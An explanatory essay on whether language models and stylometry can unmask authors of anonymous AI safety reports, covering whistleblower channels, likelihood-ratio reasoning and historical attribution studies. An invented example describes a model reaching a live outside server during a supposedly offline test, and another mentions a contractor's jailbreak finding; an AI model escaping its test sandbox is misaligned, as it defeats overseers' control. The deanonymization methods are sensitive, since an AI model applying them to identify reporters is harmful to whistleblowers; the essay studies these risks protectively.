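# Can language models identify the authors of anonymous safety reports from their writing style?

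## Anonymous safety reports and who might try to identify their authors

An anonymous safety report describes a hazard without telling the recipient who wrote it. For decades, aviation and medicine have used reporting systems that protect the writer, on the reasoning that the people closest to a hazard often have the most to lose by reporting it. Developers of advanced AI models now run similar channels, and California law requires the largest developers to do so.

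The recipient of a confidential report knows who wrote it and promises not to reveal the name. An anonymous writer instead depends on the recipient not knowing who they are. The recipient may still find out through re-identification, which means finding out who wrote, or is described in, a text from which someone removed the names.

Removing the name from a report doesn't change its writing style. Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, here used to infer who wrote a text, is older than the computer and for most of its history required a specialist. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, anyone can try it by pasting a text into a chatbot. How often this succeeds depends on the text, who reads it and what other material that reader has.

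### What people report without a name

Three invented texts show the range.

An engineer on a model-testing team writes the incident report. During a test that should have run offline, a model reached a live outside server, and the summary the company prepared for release omits the episode. The engineer types about 600 words into the company's hotline form, including the sentence "Tuesday's run touched a real host, twice, and as far as I can tell nobody upstream knows."

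The red-team finding comes from a contractor. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does, and AI developers hire outside firms to do it. The contractor has found a type of request that gets past a model's safeguards and writes it up in two pages, mostly transcripts, with a judgement of how serious the gap is. The cover has the firm's name on it but not the contractor's.

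A staff survey asks employees to rate how safe they feel raising concerns and offers a box for comments, where one employee writes a single sentence: "Honestly the launch reviews feel like theatre ; we sign what is already decided."

Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a text like the incident report arrives through the Integrity Line, a hotline for spoken and written reports. The Compliance team manages the line and reviews safety concerns with subject-matter experts. A concern may then go to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. OpenAI shares each report only with people who need to know. But the policy contains no instruction to paraphrase the text before sharing it, and the experts best able to judge Tuesday's run may well be colleagues who have read the engineer's messages for years. OpenAI also advises staff that safety concerns are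 often best raised in ordinary business discussion, because evaluating them takes so much context. An engineer who follows that advice, gets nowhere and then uses the hotline has already told colleagues what the report will contain.

The company may also have to report the episode to the state. Kodama and Chen (2026) write in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, that California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. The company writes this report itself and need not include the engineer's sentences.

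The contractor's two pages go to the contractor's firm and then to the developer's safety staff, who need the exact transcripts to close the gap. The public usually reads a different document, such as a system card, which describes a model's tests. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on their safety practices in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), that it has the final say over what its system cards include from outside evaluators. Google DeepMind said the same about its model cards. Some of OpenAI's evaluators do publish in their own words, after the company has reviewed the text for confidential material.

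The developer knows which firm it hired, so the finding can hide only which individual wrote it. If a test log ties a transcript to one tester's account, that person can be identified without analyzing writing style. Such a log may not exist. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it does not log what outside evaluators type before a release, though evaluators share prompts and responses where both sides agree. OpenAI offers to retain nothing on request, where technically feasible.

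The Future of Life Institute counts it as good practice for a company to run at least one anonymised survey in which 70 per cent or more of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Tick boxes are enough to measure this, but a comment box also collects staff's own wording. The outside vendor or human resources department running the survey reads the comments as typed, and managers may then receive them verbatim, sorted by team. If the invitations went out as personal links, the operator can match each answer to a person, so the survey is confidential rather than anonymous, even if the invitation called it anonymous.

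### The channels and their legal basis

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. A clause that Kodama and Chen quote requires a large frontier developer to provide "a reasonable internal process through which a covered employee may anonymously disclose information". The employee must believe in good faith that the information indicates either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. The company must also send the discloser a monthly update on its investigation and response, which implies some way of writing back to a person it cannot name. The clause contains no technical standard for anonymity and no rule for handling the report's wording.

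A "large" developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) put only one publicly known company, OpenAI, in that class as of 26 January 2026.

The act covers only some of a company's staff, whom Kodama and Chen describe as California-based employees responsible for assessing or managing risk. If a company opened its reporting line only to them, it would know before reading a report that the writer belonged to that group. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the legislature also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, so the red-team contractor would not be protected under it.

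Illinois has adopted the same duty, including monthly updates, and its whistleblower obligations begin on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Future of Life Institute lists the Illinois channel as one for anonymous disclosure, but the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the channels "confidential" in its summary of the same act, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Lawyers often use the two words loosely, but the difference matters to an employee deciding whether to enter a name on a form.

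In Europe, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people bypass the company and report to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) dates the launch to the end of November 2025 and lists contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the eligible users, alongside employees. Contractors, whom California left out, may therefore qualify here if they worked for a provider within the AI Office's remit. Reporters can remain anonymous while attaching documents, following the case and answering questions through a secure inbox. If they give a name, the report is confidential, and the AI Office commits to documented procedures for protecting their identity. The tool accepts any official EU language, but writing in Danish about a Californian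 company would narrow the list of possible authors. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* is open to a wider public but is expressly not anonymous, and complainants must supply identification and contact details.

OpenAI introduced an anonymous reporting line, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. It promises to ask any follow-up questions through the line in a way that preserves anonymity. Reports to a manager, the legal department or human resources are confidential at best. An appendix to the policy makes an exception for Korea, where OpenAI may need to confirm the identity of someone who reports workplace or sexual harassment.

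Anthropic's equivalent policy covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for managing severe risks. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), which records companies' own answers, Anthropic described its whistleblowing policy as non-public. The reporting policy is now public, and the page for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists an update to it on 24 March 2026. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic full marks for anonymous two-way reporting, for a channel run by an outside provider, and for confidentiality for people who give their names. In the same table, OpenAI received zero for anonymous two-way reporting, which is hard to reconcile with the text of its policy.

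The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own, and its staff rely on the arrangements of its parent, Alphabet. Alphabet's *Code of Conduct* directs people who want to remain anonymous to a helpline. Alphabet warns that it cannot contact anonymous reporters and asks them to check back in case it needs clarification. Google also accepts anonymous letters by post to the audit committee of Alphabet's board about misconduct by the chief executive or other top managers. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that specific technical measures protect anonymous reporters. OpenAI and Anthropic chose a fuller answer that also included confidentiality commitments for reporters who give their names.

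Other companies give less detail. In the same set of answers, xAI said it allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical measures. Mistral says it has an anonymous channel. Meta is drafting a protocol that would let employees report anonymously and would send every report to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in 2026 and gave none of them points for publishing figures such as the share of reports that arrive anonymously, or for having a clear policy on how long they keep reports before deleting them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many anonymous reports exist or how long they remain available to an investigator.

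The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) runs a service called Third Opinion for insiders who want advice before they report anything. An insider sends a question through a tool based on Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address by relaying traffic through several computers. AIWI and the insider then choose independent experts, and AIWI arranges an anonymous exchange of questions and answers. The service is meant to let insiders check a concern without disclosing confidential information, which should also keep identifying facts out of their questions. If the insider is still worried afterwards, AIWI helps them find organisations whose advice is legally privileged. An insider who hires a lawyer under their own name is no longer anonymous to that lawyer and relies on the lawyer to keep their identity confidential.

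### What encryption and metadata removal leave in place

*Call on AI Companies* quotes current and former AI employees calling for a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with boards, regulators and an independent organisation. With present tools, they could mostly verify how a report is sent and what metadata is kept. Encryption scrambles a message so that nobody between writer and reader can read it. Metadata is information about a message, such as the time of sending, the internet address or the author field of an attached file, and a well-built hotline strips it or never collects it. OpenAI promises staff that it has "no way to access the metadata to determine your identity".

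These protections matter because metadata can identify a writer outright, but they don't change the wording. Even over an encrypted channel, the compliance officer receives the incident report exactly as the engineer wrote it. Two-way contact increases the exposure, since each answer to a follow-up question gives the reader more of the writer's prose. It also makes the report far more useful, because without it investigators can't ask the writer to clarify a vague report.

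### Three investigators and what each holds

The employer has the most information for identifying who wrote a report. Its staff list gives it a candidate pool, the set of people an investigator considers as possible authors. Its years of staff chat messages, design documents and code comments serve as reference text, writing of known authorship to compare with the anonymous report. It also has access logs. If a report describes the results of Tuesday's run and the logs show that six people opened them, the employer has cut thousands of candidates to six without looking at style, and the logs contribute more than the writing style to any identification that follows. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, argues that new employer AI and surveillance have increased the risks for potential leakers in the technology industry, and OpenAI has reportedly searched for leakers among its own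 staff.

A company doesn't have to bring all this together in one place, and a careful one keeps the hotline separate from the logs. It is unclear from OpenAI's policy how far the company separates them. After checking for conflicts of interest, OpenAI sends reports of misconduct to one of several investigation teams, including Security. Its list of misconduct includes leaks to the media, so the same team could handle both an anonymous report and a leak inquiry.

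An outsider with only a public model is at the other extreme. This might be a journalist, a rival or a stranger on a forum who sees the survey answer after someone has leaked it. The outsider has the text and whatever a commercial chatbot learned in training or can find by searching, but no staff list, private messages or logs. That is little help in identifying an engineer who has never published anything. A researcher with ten years of blog posts under their own name is more exposed, because the writing needed for comparison is already public.

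Recipients might also try to identify who wrote a report. They include compliance officers, hotline vendors, officials at the AI Office and analysts who read survey comments. They hold the complete original, the attachments and the follow-up exchange, and many know the organisation well enough to guess the writer. One danger is that a recipient will be curious enough to paste the report into a chatbot and ask who wrote it, which takes a minute. Unless a rule forbids trying to identify reporters, only professional restraint prevents this.

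A recipient may also be legally compelled to disclose information about a report, and the risk to the reporter then depends on whether the report is confidential or anonymous. A recipient of a confidential report who receives a valid court order may have to hand over the reporter's name. A recipient of an anonymous report has no name to give but does have the text, and anyone who obtains the text can try to identify the writer from it. OpenAI promises staff in the EU that, without explicit consent, it will not disclose a reporter's identity, or "information from which their identity may be directly or indirectly deduced", beyond authorised personnel. It makes an exception where the law requires disclosure, and says it will notify the reporter beforehand where it legally can. On a plain reading, the quoted phrase would cover a distinctive writing style, though nothing in the policy suggests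 that OpenAI had that in mind.

### The terms of attribution

Both style and content can help identify who wrote a report. Style cues are features of how something is said, such as function words (small words like "of" and "but"), punctuation, spelling, syntax and layout. The space before the semicolon in the survey answer, for example, might point to someone who learned to type in French. Content cues are features of what is said, such as facts, projects, opinions and works cited. The survey answer also mentions that the writer signs off launch reviews, which would probably help a colleague more than the stray space. A stylometric study of the sentence would count its punctuation and function words and ignore the launch reviews. A language model processes both kinds of cue at once, so when it names the right person it is often hard to tell which cue it relied on. The difference matters for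 defence because rewriting a report can remove the stray space, but it can't remove the launch reviews without removing the complaint.

Investigators can ask three questions about who wrote a text. Closed-set attribution means choosing the author from a pool known to contain that author, as when an employer is certain that one of the six people who opened Tuesday's results wrote the incident report. If the employer is wrong and a seventh person wrote it, a closed-set method that cannot abstain will still name one of the six. Open-set attribution means naming the author, or abstaining, when the author may be outside the pool or there is no pool. The stranger with the leaked survey answer faces this problem, and the right response will usually be to abstain. Authorship verification means deciding whether two texts have the same author. A compliance officer might compare the incident report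 with an unsigned complaint from the spring. Finding that the same person wrote both would not identify that person, but it would let the officer combine the clues in the two texts.

Attempts to identify authors can be measured by precision, the share of named authors who are correct, and recall, the share of identifiable authors who are correctly named. Suppose a survey brings in 200 comments, all from employees whose messages the company holds, and a model names an author for 40 of them and abstains on the rest. If 30 of the names are right, precision is 75 per cent (30 of 40) and recall is 15 per cent (30 of 200). Most of the writers remain unidentified, but 30 are exposed and ten comments are attributed to people who did not write them. An investigator can usually raise precision by having the model answer only when its confidence is high, but this lowers recall.

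## How pool size and prior odds limit what style can prove

An anonymous report can closely match one employee's writing even if someone else wrote it, because other employees may write similarly. The probability that the match is right depends on how unusual the shared style is and how many people could have written the report. Probability theory provides a method for combining these two factors, and forensic scientists use the same method for DNA, fingerprints and voices.

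### The likelihood ratio and Bayes' rule

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports one explanation over another. For authorship, it is the probability of this match if the candidate wrote the report, divided by its probability if someone else did. *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* (2024), a study of how to test authorship methods, treats the top of the fraction as similarity and the bottom as typicality. Two texts can be very similar and still give a ratio near 1 if most of the office writes that way. A ratio of 10 means the match is ten times as likely if the candidate wrote the report as it is if someone else did. A ratio below 1 is evidence against the candidate being the author.

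This is not the probability that the candidate wrote the report. To get that, Bayes' rule also needs the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone compared the writing:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If 1,000 people are equally likely to be the author, each starts with odds of 1 to 999.

Leaving out the prior odds can do harm. Slooten and Meester (2012), in *Forensic identification*, describe the 1968 trial of a Californian couple who matched eyewitness descriptions. The prosecution estimated that only one couple in 12 million would match, and the jury convicted them. The verdict was later overturned, essentially because of flaws in the statistical reasoning. Among millions of couples, even a description that rare may fit more than one.

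### A pool of 1,000 and a pool of 20

Suppose that one of a company's 1,000 staff wrote the incident report, and that nobody has a reason to suspect one person more than another. The report's style matches an engineer's messages, and such a match is 500 times likelier for the true author than for an average colleague. In a pool of N people, the probability that the engineer wrote it is:

500 / (500 + N − 1)

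With 1,000 staff this comes to 500/1,499, or about 33 per cent. The engineer probably did not write the report, even though only one colleague in 500 would match this well by chance. Slooten and Meester explain the result with the "island problem", in which one of a known number of islanders has committed a crime and a suspect shares a trait with the culprit. If one in 500 of the other staff would match, a company of 1,000 will contain the author and, on average, two other people who match, so the engineer is one of about three candidates.

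Now suppose access logs show that only 20 people, including the engineer, had seen the facts in the report. The probability rises to 500/519, or about 96 per cent. The style evidence is the same, but only 19 other people could now match the report's style by chance.

The table adds a much weaker match, one that is only ten times likelier for the true author.

| People in the pool | Bits needed to single out one | Probability with a ratio of 10 | Probability with a ratio of 500 |
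|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 | 67% | 99% |
| 20 | 4.3 | 34% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 1% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 0.1% | 5% |

A likelihood ratio of 10 does little to identify the author among the whole staff, but it is enough to make one person the likely author if the pool is only the six people who opened Tuesday's results. An employer whose logs narrow the pool this way therefore needs little stylometric evidence, while an outsider without logs needs a great deal.

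The second column measures information in bits, which EFF, a digital rights organisation, explains in a primer on identifying people from scattered facts. Each bit halves the number of possible people, so singling out one person among N takes log₂ N bits, or about 10 for 1,000 staff and 33 for everyone on Earth. A ratio of 500 gives about nine bits, one too few to single out one person among the 1,000 staff. Cutting the pool from 1,000 to 20 gives 5.6 bits before anyone looks at style. Even ten bits would only make the engineer about as likely as not to be the author of a report from a staff of 1,000, though each further bit would double the odds.

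Averages can understate the risk to the people most exposed. Low Entropy's *Entropy and Privacy Analysis*, a blog post about online advertising, divides 100 people into a group of 99 and a group of one. Learning someone's group reveals 0.08 bits on average, but 6.64 bits for the lone person, which is enough to identify them. If only one person in an office of 100 types a space before a semicolon, that habit also identifies them, even if it reveals little about everyone else.

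Investigators rarely consider everyone equally likely to have written a report. An engineer who raised the same concern in a meeting without result is an obvious suspect. If an investigator already puts the probability that this engineer wrote the report at 50 per cent, stylistic evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises it to 91 per cent. But much of that figure comes from the investigator's assumption that the person who complained openly also complained anonymously. A quieter colleague who heard the complaint and agreed with it may have written the report instead.

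Some researchers also object to equal prior odds. *Assessing forensic evidence by computing belief functions* (2015) treats it as unreasonable to give an islander any prior probability of guilt merely for living on the island. It proposes starting with full belief that the culprit is somewhere on the island and no belief that any particular islander is guilty. Slooten and Meester find calculations that start from equal odds useful for comparing formulas, but doubt that courts could use them.

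### When style and access records overlap

Multiplying the evidence from style by the evidence from access logs is valid only if the two are independent. EFF gives birthdays and star signs as a simple example of dependent facts. A birthday supplies 8.5 bits and a star sign 3.6, but anyone who knows the birthday learns nothing more from the star sign.

People who work together often write alike, so the evidence from style can overlap with the evidence from access. The ratio of 500 compared the engineer with an average colleague across the company, but the 20 people with access may all belong to one testing team, use the same templates and edit each other's drafts. If the match is only 20 times more likely for the engineer than for a teammate, the probability that the engineer wrote the report is 20/39, or 51 per cent, instead of 96 per cent. The investigator should therefore measure how common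 the style is among those 20 people.

An investigator can also count the same clue twice. A language model may link the report to the engineer because both discuss Tuesday's run, but the logs have already limited the pool to people who knew about it. Some stylometric methods guard against this by masking content, but a chatbot reading the original report does not. For example, Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026) replace topic words with grammatical labels in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, so that "the cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N".

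Style cues also overlap. In *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese*, Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of posts of about 1,000 characters by 2,287 Japanese bloggers, using five kinds of style feature. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is useless. The best single feature, pairs of adjacent characters, scored 0.47, and all five together scored 0.44. Five cues that point to the same author may therefore be only slightly stronger evidence than one. The researchers multiply likelihood ratios only when they are independent. When evidence overlaps, they use texts by known authors to learn how much weight to give each feature.

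The ratio of 500 is also an estimate. Slooten and Meester show that ignoring uncertainty about how rare a trait is disadvantages the suspect. If the standard deviation is as large as the estimated rarity, the ratio effectively falls from 500 to 250. The engineer's probability then drops from 33 to 20 per cent among 1,000 staff, but only from 96 to 93 per cent among 20.

### When the author may be outside the pool

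All these figures assume that the author is in the pool. A contractor may have written the report, or a former employee, or someone whose messages the company does not hold. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, who tested how well language models match online accounts to people, give a formula for precision that allows for this:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1−π)·FPIR)

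- π is the share of anonymous texts whose author is in the pool.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of those texts for which the method names the right author. It is the same as recall.
- FMR, the false match rate, is the share of those same texts for which the method names the wrong person.
- FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of texts by authors outside the pool for which the method names anyone at all.

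A method with a TPR of 0.5, an FMR of 0.03 and an FPIR of 0.03 would have a precision of 0.5/0.53, or 94 per cent, if the author were always in the pool (π = 1). If the author were in the pool only one time in ten (π = 0.1), precision would fall to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.003 + 0.027), or 62.5 per cent.

In that second case, people in the pool wrote 100 of every 1,000 reports. The method names the right author for 50 of these and the wrong one for three. Outsiders wrote the other 900, and the method wrongly attributes 27 of those to people in the pool. It therefore produces 80 names, of which 30 are wrong. If π falls to 0.01, precision is 14 per cent, so most of the names are wrong.

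A vendor could honestly advertise this method as 94 per cent precise after testing it only on texts by people in the pool. At a company where π is 0.1, there is more than a one in three chance that a colleague the method names is innocent. The company may not realise this, because it cannot measure π without finding out who wrote its anonymous reports. A denial does not help the colleague much, since the true author would probably deny it too. Evidence that the colleague never had access to the facts in the report would help far more.

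If the method wrongly identifies an innocent colleague because they write like the true author, it may well identify them again when that author sends another report. A manager could take the second match as confirmation, although both matches largely reflect the same similarity in style.

Widening the pool makes it more likely to include the author, but it also adds people who may match by chance. Suppose one in 500 people who didn't write the report would match its style, and a shortlist of 20 has a 90 per cent chance of including the author. If exactly one person on the shortlist matches, a formula from Slooten and Meester gives a probability of more than 99 per cent that this person is the author. If the employer instead searches all 1,000 staff, and this raises the chance of including the author only to 95 per cent, the probability that a lone match is the author falls to about 90 per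 cent.

An investigator can instead name people only when the method is highly confident, but the rarer true matches are, the fewer mistakes the method can make and still be reliable. Lermen and colleagues, whose method relies mainly on content cues, report at least 9 per cent recall at 90 per cent precision even if only one account in 10,000 has a match. By their formula, this requires a false positive identification rate of about one in a million. They had about 5,000 accounts without a match to test on, far too few to measure a rate that low.

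### Longer texts and repeated reports

A longer report contains more choices of wording to compare. If two passages are independent and each gives a likelihood ratio of 10, together they give 100. But writers repeat themselves, so passages from the same report are not fully independent, and a tenth semicolon adds less evidence than the first.

Barlow and colleagues examined this problem in LambdaG, a method that adds up evidence word by word. On its logarithmic scale, a score of 4 should mean that the evidence is 10,000 times more likely if the candidate is the author. Many raw scores fell between 50 and 100, and one exceeded 3,300. One of their corrections divides the score by the square root of the text's length, so a text four times as long typically scores twice as high instead of four times as high. If the engineer's 600 words gave a ratio of 500, then 2,400 words would give about 250,000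 with this correction, compared with more than 60 billion if every word were treated as independent evidence.

They also tested texts of different lengths, measured in tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). On emails from 40 accounts at a defunct technology company, the square root correction lowered the error score to 0.04, on the same 0-to-1 scale, when the disputed and known writing were each 9,500 tokens long. On text messages, with only about 100 tokens of known writing, all the methods scored above 0.9, which is close to useless. The engineer's incident report is within the range of lengths they tested. The one-sentence survey answer is far shorter than their shortest text, so style alone is unlikely to identify its writer unless it contains a very rare habit.

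Counting every repetition also makes it easier to frame someone. Barlow and colleagues cite the case of Jamie Starbuck, who impersonated his wife Debbie in writing. He had noticed that she used many semicolons, and he used even more. A method that counts each semicolon as separate evidence could score such an imitation as a strong match.

Someone who reports twice gives an investigator more writing and often more facts. Suppose each report gives a ratio of 10 and the two are independent. In a pool of 20, the probability rises from 34 per cent after one report to 84 per cent after both. If only three of the 20 had access to the facts in the second report, the probability after both reaches 98 per cent. But the investigator first has to know that the same person wrote both. A hotline with a two-way inbox makes this easy for messages within one case, because they arrive in the same thread. For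 separate reports, the investigator needs authorship verification, and a mistaken match combines clues about two different people.

### What forensic linguists require before they state a conclusion

Forensic linguists who use likelihood ratios report how strongly the evidence supports one explanation over the other, and leave the judge or jury to decide who wrote the text. Ghatpande and colleagues think an expert who asserts authorship goes beyond the expert's role. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), the paper on LambdaG, gives the expert the same limited task. According to *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison*, the limit has a logical reason as well as a legal one, since an expert cannot calculate the posterior odds without knowing what the court believed beforehand.

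The likelihood ratio must also be calibrated. Barlow and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on 70 per cent of the days forecast to have a 70 per cent chance of rain. An uncalibrated method may rank the candidates correctly and still greatly exaggerate the evidence against the top candidate.

A linguist has to test a method under the conditions of the case, and on relevant data, before relying on it. *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* reports experiments on pairs of Amazon reviews with different topics, since the texts compared in real cases usually differ in topic too. It concludes that tests which ignore such differences can mislead a court. For the incident report, a relevant test would compare hotline-style reports of about 600 words with chat messages, using writers from similar teams. Grant (2022), in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship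 Analysis*, wants linguists to validate the procedure for answering the question in the case, rather than a system in general. Ainsworth and Juola (2019), in *Who Wrote This?*, put the most weight on testing validity and measuring error rates. Some specialists doubt that the same validation rules suit every forensic method.

These are standards for evidence in court, and a manager who pastes a report into a chatbot can ignore them. If the chatbot names someone and states 90 per cent confidence, the manager does not know what prior odds the figure is based on or how often such answers are wrong.

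## Stylometry experiments before large language models

Decades before chatbots existed, researchers were measuring how often stylometric methods identify the right author. They studied political essays, novels, blogs and office email rather than safety reports, and usually had far more text than a hotline report contains. Most of their methods count features of a text, so anyone can check which features pointed to an author.

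### Function words and the Federalist Papers

In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay anonymously published 77 newspaper essays urging New York to ratify the US Constitution. Later lists disagreed about whether Hamilton or Madison wrote 12 of them. Mosteller and Wallace treated the dispute as a statistical problem in *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (1963).

The two men wrote very much alike. Sentences in their undisputed essays averaged 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison, so Mosteller and Wallace counted particular words instead. They distrusted words like "war", whose frequency depends on the subject, and preferred function words, which a writer uses at a fairly steady rate whatever the subject. The best was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in 6,000.

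They converted such counts into odds with Bayes' rule. In their simplified example, Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times, so a 2,000-word essay should contain it 0.5 times on average if Hamilton wrote it and once if Madison did. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, gives the probability of finding it exactly four times:

P(4) = e^(−λ) × λ⁴ / 4!

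Here λ is the expected number of uses. The result is 0.00158 for Hamilton and 0.0153 for Madison, a likelihood ratio of about 10 in Madison's favour. A reader who started at 999 to 1 for Hamilton would still favour him by about 100 to 1. They then multiplied the ratios for separate words, treating the words as independent.

The full analysis used the rates of 30 words, which Mosteller and Wallace estimated from 94,000 words of text by Hamilton and 114,000 by Madison. The evidence favoured Madison for all 12 essays. It was weakest for No. 55, at 80 to 1 after they corrected for known exaggerations. For ten of the essays the uncorrected odds exceeded 100,000 to 1, but they didn't take these figures at face value, partly because the odds depended on the formula. For one essay of known authorship, switching between the Poisson distribution and a formula that lets a writer's habits vary from essay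 to essay changed the odds by a factor of 22,000. They thought even thousands to one might be a bit extreme, given the chance that they had made a calculation error or that one man had heavily revised the other's draft. A later critic has argued that many of the 12 essays were collaborations, a possibility the analysis left out because it compared only Hamilton and Madison as sole authors.

In a simpler analysis, Mosteller and Wallace chose and weighted words using half of the known writings, then tested them on the other half. The gap between the two authors' average scores shrank from 6.9 standard deviations on the first half to 4.5 on the second. "Upon" separated the authors equally well on both halves, but the gap from a group of words with more definite meanings, including "innovation" and "vigor", fell from 2.7 to 0.9. Those words had mostly reflected the topics of the first half.

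An employer would usually face a harder problem than attributing the disputed Federalist essays. Those essays had only two serious candidates, each with a book's worth of known writing, and even the shortest Federalist essay is 50% longer than the engineer's 600-word incident report.

### Burrows's Delta

In 2002 John Burrows proposed a simpler measure, Delta, that works with any number of candidates. It became the most established measure of stylistic difference in literary studies, according to Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution*. The analyst lists the most frequent words in a collection and converts each text's rate for each word into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from the collection's average:

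z = (rate in this text − average rate) / standard deviation

Delta is then the mean absolute difference between two texts' z-scores, as *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* defines it. For n words:

Delta = (1/n) × Σ |z(report) − z(candidate)|

The candidate with the smallest Delta is the best match. The invented example below uses only three words to compare the incident report with two colleagues' writing. Rates are per thousand words, with z-scores in brackets.

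| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Report | Colleague A | Colleague B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50 | 10 | 60 (1.0) | 55 (0.5) | 40 (−1.0) |
| but | 6 | 2 | 10 (2.0) | 9 (1.5) | 5 (−0.5) |
| which | 4 | 1 | 5 (1.0) | 3.5 (−0.5) | 5 (1.0) |

For colleague A, the differences are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so Delta is 0.83. For colleague B, they are 2.0, 2.5 and 0, so Delta is 1.5. A is the closer match, although B uses "which" at exactly the report's rate. Using z-scores keeps very common words from dominating Delta. B's rate for "the" is 20 away from the report's and B's rate for "but" is only 5 away, yet "but" adds more to Delta because people's use of it varies less.

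Three words are far too few in practice. The report contains "which" three times, and a fourth use would raise the word's z-score by 1.7, more than the gap between A and the report on any of the three words. Delta is a distance, not a likelihood ratio, and by itself it provides no way to decline to name an author.

Evert and colleagues tested versions of Delta on 75 novels by 25 authors in each of three languages, English, French and German. The best version compares the pattern of high and low z-scores and ignores how extreme they are overall. It grouped most of the novels correctly by author across a wide range of word-list lengths. In a follow-up, *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution*, Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2017) found that the useful information lies in this pattern across the most frequent words rather than in a few particular ones, so a novelist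 would probably still be recognisable after giving up one favourite word.

### Character n-grams and Writeprints

Counting words misses spelling and punctuation. Character n-grams, which are runs of n adjacent characters, capture both. The word "theatre" in the survey answer contains the three-character runs "the", "hea", "eat", "atr" and "tre", and the last reflects a British spelling. N-grams also capture the space before the semicolon, even if the analyst is unaware of the habit. But they pick up content too. The incident report would yield fragments of "run" and "host", which reveal its subject.

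Writeprints, a large feature set from 2008, includes word lengths, vocabulary richness, letter and digit frequencies, function words, punctuation, sequences of parts of speech and misspellings, according to *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments* (Overdorf and Greenstadt, 2016). The original version also covers layout. Writeprints includes whole words and word sequences too, so a high score with the full set isn't evidence about style alone. Overdorf and Greenstadt report that the best methods of the time could identify the author from among 50 people with over 90 per cent accuracy, provided the anonymous and known texts were of the same kind.

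### A search through 100,000 blogs

Until 2012, few researchers had tested stylometry on more than a few hundred authors. Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues tested it on 100,000 in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (2012). They removed a few posts, typically three, from a blog, treated them as anonymous, and had a program work out which blog they came from. Narayanan describes the design in a blog post, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012). The program reduced each post to about 1,200 numbers. To keep content out of these numbers, the researchers removed signatures and counted function words rather than topic words.

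The program's first guess was right 20 per cent of the time, compared with once in 100,000 attempts for blind guessing. The right blog was among its top 20 guesses in 35 per cent of cases. Such a shortlist could be enough for an investigator with other evidence, and Narayanan mentions login times as one way to narrow it. The average blog had 20 posts of reference text, and the success rate rose to between 30 and 35 per cent for authors with 40 to 50 posts.

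Letting the program abstain when it was unsure raised precision from 20 to over 80 per cent but halved the share of authors it correctly identified to 10 per cent. Out of 1,000 bloggers, it would name about 125 and get about 100 of them right. However, the author was always in the pool in this test, which made precision higher than it would be if some authors were missing.

Narayanan and colleagues also found about 2,000 pairs of blogs, each pair written by one person, and used one blog in each pair to search for the other. The first guess was now right only about 12 per cent of the time, even though the program had a whole blog to work from instead of three posts. Letting the program abstain raised its precision to just over 50 per cent. Narayanan noted that manually changing one's writing style appeared to be enough to defeat the program.

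### The Enron emails

An archive of email from the American energy company Enron is the closest thing in this research to an employer's files. Allison and Guthrie note in *Authorship Attribution of E-Mail* that researchers value it because it is largely unfiltered. In *Using Language Patterns to Identify Anonymous E-Mail*, Schneier (2011) describes a test in which Fung and colleagues took ten emails from each of ten employees and identified the writer with 80 to 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Schneier commented that the technique works only with a limited number of possible authors. Another email classifier, tested on the same archive, was right 94 per cent of the time with ten candidates, 89 per cent with 25 and 81 per cent with 50.

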